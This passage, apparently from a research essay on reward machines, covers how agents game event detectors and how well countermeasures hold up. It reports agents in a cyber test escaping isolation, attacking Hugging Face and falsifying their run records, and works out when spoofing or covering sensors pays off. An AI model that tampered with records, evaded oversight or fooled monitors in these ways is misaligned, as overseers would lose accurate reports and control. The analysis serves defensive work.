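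*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) comes closest to testing a language-model agent rewarded by an automaton. It presents a hidden automaton to the agent as text from a software tool and tests whether training on reward teaches the agent to track the automaton's state. In one test with PPO, the reward showed no upward trend over 300 rounds of training and three random seeds. An agent that has not learned to track the state is unlikely to have learned to exploit it, so the experiment does not show whether such agents would game the event detectors.

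### Agents that planned around a check nobody had built

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

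The agents soon found a way to produce the proof without breaking into the target. But they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof improperly. They called an agent that had already seen its proof "poisoned" because they expected this to invalidate any later success. In effect, they planned as if the scorer were a machine with a rejecting state it could never leave.

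METR understands that OpenAI had not put this check in place. The agents still extensively researched how to change their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified parts. Falsifying a record corrupts the detector's input, but here there was no check whose outcome it could change. The incident is evidence that agents will work to defeat a check with memory when they expect one, but it does not show that such a check can be beaten.

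Some agents that considered themselves poisoned also joined experiments that risked their own tasks, to gain information for the other agents. A permanent penalty can have a similar effect in a reward machine. Once the agent enters a state where it can no longer receive any reward, breaking more rules does not reduce its reward.

These figures are not a rate for agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that used the message board, and many of the agents it studied had impossible tasks. There were also so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

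Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had exploited the same internal system for more than two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training them, and argues that this training reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover that period. If Rogero is right, training rewarded agents for breaking the rules, but he does not identify a specific check that led to this reward by recording a false success.

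## How well the countermeasures are supported

Leaving the detector out of the reward is the surest way to keep an agent from being rewarded for false events. Luo and colleagues did this by rewarding the drawer robot for true task completion. Designers who cannot observe the true outcome can still change the reward machine, the detectors or the training method. The support for these changes ranges from proofs that rely on strong assumptions to simple arithmetic.

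### Approval that expires

In the warehouse machine, an approved robot benefits when the detector emits no label, but requiring a positive label on every step would penalise an obedient robot for every miss. A milder rule lets the approval expire, for example by suspending the robot after three steps in a row without the label "camera sees the aisle". If the detector misses this label on 10% of steps, independently, an obedient robot is wrongly suspended about once in 1,110 steps. A robot that leaves the lens covered can collect at most three more rewards, worth 2.44, compared with 9 if the approval never ended.

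The rule works against lasting avoidance and a crashed classifier, but not against a robot that covers the lens, drives through the aisle and uncovers the lens within two steps. A limit of two steps would leave less time for this, but would wrongly suspend an obedient robot about once every 110 steps.

The choice of renewing label also matters, because a view of the empty aisle cannot correct a missed violation. A broken paper seal across the entrance could, as long as the robot cannot replace the seal.

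An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each step of the countdown. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the automaton with a runtime monitor that can store and compare numbers. In one task the paper analyses, the next step depends on whether an event has happened at least M times. A standard reward machine needs M branches for this, while the paper's specification stays the same size as M grows. A designer could use such a monitor to write "approval expires after 500 steps" or "two different inspectors must clear the robot" in a few lines.

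The monitor makes strict rules easier to write, but it assumes that the events it receives are correct. It compares each event exactly with the patterns in the specification, and the framework does not model missed or false detections. In the experiments, the agents moved around a small grid that supplied the events directly. In one task, the first letter gave a number N between 1 and 10, and the agent later had to visit another letter N times. The agents learned to do this for every value of N tested. If a fallible detector supplied the events instead, an agent that could make it read a 10 as a 1 would avoid nine visits.

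A designer might also hide the machine state so that the agent cannot see whether a trick has worked. Donnelly and colleagues did not test this as a defence, but their results suggest that it would make the task harder to learn. With N fixed at 1, agents that saw the monitor's state learned to complete the task every time. Agents in an earlier system, which did not show them that state, failed to learn the task reliably. Even with the state hidden, an agent could still tell from the reward that some tricks had worked.

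### Two checks before a suspension ends

In the original warehouse example, a robot that faked the cleared event at step 1 earned 0.65 more than it would have by obeying the rule. The fake reduced its reward by 0.5 and always worked. Suppose instead that the fake works 80% of the time and the robot can try it only once. If it fails, the robot waits for the inspector at step 5 and also loses the rewards of steps 2 to 5, worth 2.79.

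Now suppose the machine also requires a second check on the same step. A camera has to recognise the inspector, and a reader has to register the inspector's badge. The robot must give up 0.5 for each fake, and if the checks fail independently, its chance of fooling both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. But if the checks are instead two cameras that both recognise the inspector by an orange vest, the robot can fool them with one vest on a trolley.

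| Checks on "cleared" | Reward given up | Chance that the fake works | Change in machine return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 80% | +0.09 |
| Two, independent | 1.0 | 64% | −0.80 |
| Two, same blind spot | 0.5 | 80% | +0.09 |

If the robot can try again on every step, with a fresh chance each time, the figures become +0.35 for one check and −0.63 for two independent ones. If the checks share a blind spot, the second adds nothing in either case. A designer therefore has to measure how often both checks fail on the same attempt, since their separate error rates don't show this. A single trick that can fool both checks is worthwhile for the robot if it works more than 77% of the time.

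Even independent checks are not enough to deter the robot from faking events if its fakes never fail. It would then gain 0.20 by faking, and the penalty for each fake would have to exceed 0.61 to deter it.

These figures apply to a robot that is deciding whether to break the rule. Its choice is different once the camera has reported a violation, correctly or not. Trying to fool both independent checks then loses the robot 0.90 in reward after discounting but recovers an average of 1.78, so it is worth trying. The second check therefore deters the violation but not attempts to escape a suspension.

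It also does not protect the violation camera, so the robot would switch from spoofing to covering the lens. A brief search found no experiment that trained agents on reward machines with expiring approvals or double checks and compared the reward machine's return with the true return.

### Sensors outside the agent's view

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues give the monitor its own sensors. This monitor, the "restraining bolt", has rules about features that the agent does not observe. It turns each rule into an automaton, tracks the automaton's state with its sensors, and sends the agent only that state and any reward.

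In one test, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can see where people and items are but cannot tell guests apart. The bolt has data on each guest's identity, age and what they have received. Its rule is that every guest gets one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot learned to follow this rule after about a minute of simulation. In the video game Breakout, two agents with different abilities learned to clear the bricks from left to right under a single bolt.

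In their main theorem, De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton's state, provided the environment updates that state correctly. This condition rules out detection errors by assumption. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained agent will obey the rules, because an optimal policy may still break them. None of the tests misled the restraining bolt's sensors.

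The proof also assumes that the agent's features, the automaton's state and the action are enough to predict the next labels, but the problem definition does not guarantee this. The assumption can fail when something lasting affects the labels but is missing from the agent's features, such as a cover on the bolt's camera.

Separate hardware that the agent cannot reach could protect the labels from corruption, but the agent could still avoid or spoof detection by affecting the scene in front of the sensors. For example, although the party robot cannot see a guest's age, it could learn by trial and error that the bolt never penalises alcohol served behind a pillar. It could use the automaton's state and the reward to work out which attempts had succeeded.

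### Several detectors with different errors

Adding cameras can remove the robot's incentive to avoid detection if it has to defeat each one separately. Suppose any camera can trigger a suspension, and each detects a violation with probability 0.9, or 0.1 when covered. Each cover reduces the robot's reward by 0.5. With one camera, the robot gains 1.13 by covering it. With two, it gains 0.30 by covering both, and with three, it loses 0.50 by covering all of them.

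But if the robot can switch off the lights for 0.5, and all three cameras then catch or miss the same violations, its gain returns to 1.13. Extra cameras also produce more false alarms. If each camera wrongly reports a violation on 1% of steps, at least one of three independent cameras does so on about 3%.

For a helpful event such as "cleared", a vote is better than requiring every detector to agree. Suppose each detector independently recognises 90% of real clearances. Two detectors that must agree pass 81% of real clearances, whereas a two-out-of-three vote passes 97% and still requires the robot to fool two detectors.

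Disagreement between sensors may also reveal tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why a set of readings looks good, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new case, though it calls this outline a "vague hope".

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In their simplest dataset, a short program starts with a diamond in a vault, and later lines may remove it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. Some programs take the diamond and alter the vault so that all three measurements still come out positive. The task is to tell these fake positives from programs in which the diamond is still there.

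The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. They train their most successful probe on programs where the measurements disagree. These programs contain signs of incomplete tampering, which the probe may then detect in programs where all three measurements agree. In the vault data, 15% of the programs outside the trusted set had inconsistent measurements and 10% were fake positives.

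The usual score is AUROC, which here measures how well a method ranks real positives above fakes. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) give the original scores as 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on a set of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditor. Their own runs of the same method reached 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect the underlying models differed slightly and caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

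The probe did less well on a third dataset and failed on the fourth, where the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that engineers will soon face. None of their methods closed much of the gap to a classifier trained on the true answers, and simple baselines did better than the probes. They attribute the failure mainly to the model's poor predictions of the measurements themselves. The dataset also lacks failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence.

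If an agent were careful enough never to leave tampering half-finished, the probe would have no training examples. Daniels and colleagues offer an alternative, ACE, that does not use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to agree on trusted cases and disagree on some of the new ones. The cases they disagree about are candidates for tampering. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe's AUROC on the vault data. On the stories it did worse than the probe but much better than the simple baselines. The user must guess the minimum share of disagreements. Daniels and colleagues set this to 10%, close to the actual share of fake positives, which a designer may not know.

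Even a high AUROC can leave many flagged cases to check. If the scores of real and fake successes follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.985 means that catching 95% of the fakes also flags about 8% of the real successes. At an AUROC of 0.95, it flags about 25% of them. If one apparent success in a thousand is fake, nearly all the flagged cases would be real successes at either AUROC.

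The larger limitation is that people and programs constructed the tampering in these datasets, and no agent learned it or trained against the probe. If a trainer withholds reward whenever the probe flags a case, the probe becomes another detector that the agent can learn to fool. A reader's comment on the forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks in the first place.

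Adding more probes may not help much. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly for some named characters and to use a faulty rule for others, then looked for the faulty rule in the models' internal activity. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.94 on one model but 0.79 on another. Detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with a correlation of 0.97 between two of the detectors.

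Those two detectors used the same internal activity, so some similarity is unsurprising. The correlation is between their average scores on whole datasets, so it does not show that they missed the same individual cases. It is still a reason not to treat two ways of scoring the same data as independent checks. Johnston and colleagues also found that detection mostly got harder when they used a wider range of names, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising names.

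A different countermeasure is to check whether an event's expected consequences occur. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal model to tell a wrong measurement from a real change in how a system works. For example, real coffee should add weight to the robot's tray, so if the coffee label appears and the weight does not change, the label is probably wrong. To pass both checks, an agent would also have to fake the added weight, which may be easy if any heavy object will do.

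### Looking again at doubtful events

A second observation can settle a doubtful label. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method by Ghasemi and colleagues in which an agent plans its movements and observations together. The agent has a task with rules about order and timing in a partly known environment, and the method gives a probabilistic guarantee of success. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) presents a planner whose paths are correct with a certain probability, without assuming a model of the sensor's errors. Conformal methods set their margins from errors on past data. In their standard form, their guarantee applies to new cases drawn in the same way as that data, so it does not cover cases an agent sought out because the sensor fails there.

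A second check can make a detection much more reliable. In OfficeWorld, when the 99% accurate coffee sensor fires once, the probability that coffee is there is 65%. If a second sensor with the same accuracy and independent errors also fires, the probability rises to 99.5%. If the second sensor always repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 65%. The robot that digs repeatedly in the same place has the same problem.

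Active perception is designed for agents that benefit from knowing the truth. An agent that earns reward from labels would repeat an observation only when the label would reduce its reward, so the overseer should decide when to repeat an observation and from which angle. Random inspections could also end a lasting error sooner, if the agent cannot predict them or distort their results.

### Changing what the agent optimises

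Among the training methods, the short horizon used by Farquhar and colleagues has the most direct experimental support, though only against multi-step tricks. The other ideas are supported mainly by formal analysis.

Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that, combined, can remove the incentive for both reward function tampering and input tampering. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that these solutions remove causal links through which an agent would gain from tampering. It lists as a separate problem an agent's influence over the people who train a learned reward model. A detector that learns from human labels has the same weakness, since an agent could mislead the people who label its behaviour.

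One approach has the agent evaluate every plan with its current reward function. Suppose the warehouse robot could rewrite δᵣ so that suspension gives a reward of 100 per step. The current δᵣ still gives suspension a reward of 0, so the robot gains nothing from the rewrite. But a faked cleared label leads to the approved state, which the current machine rewards. The robot still gains 0.65 in the original example and 1.50 from deleting the violation label. Optimising the current reward function therefore protects the machine from being rewritten, but leaves all three ways of gaming the detector open.

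The agent has an incentive to falsify inputs unless its reward depends on what probably happened. The trainer can base the reward on a belief about what happened, formed from the agent's whole history, including its actions. A robot that has covered the camera and driven through the aisle then counts as a violator whatever the camera reports. This protection depends on how accurate the belief is. Prob-IRM does not provide it, because its belief rests on sensor readings alone.

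Alternatively, the reward function can take the history itself as input and penalise covering the camera. The designer then has a new detection problem, because they must recognise that act, and every other trick with the same effect, in raw observations. Neither approach stops an agent from rewriting the program that computes the belief or the reward, so a designer would also need to protect the reward function.

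Cross-checking reward data, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues considered in 2017, is another way to address false inputs. The simplest version is a majority vote. If at most q of 2q + 1 reports about an event can be false, the majority is right, so three reports can tolerate one false one. This guarantee no longer holds if the agent can falsify a second report, or if all three come from the same faulty camera.

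Limited optimisation reduces how hard the agent searches for a high score. Suppose 20 honest plans have scores that match their true values, all at least 0.8 but below 1, while one plan that fools the detector scores 1 but has a true value of 0. An agent that picks the highest score always chooses the plan that fools the detector, whereas one that picks at random from all 21 chooses it about 5% of the time and gets an average true value of at least 0.76. Limited optimisation helps against both false inputs and a rewritten reward function, as long as few of the acceptable plans involve either.

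That condition fails when gaming is already common. For example, limited optimisation would have kept many of the drawer robot's wrong-drawer attempts, because they were frequent before training and scored well. The risk also grows with repeated choices. After 15 independent choices from the 21 plans, the agent has a 52% chance of having picked the fake at least once, and in a reward machine that never resets, one false label may be enough to keep the reward coming.
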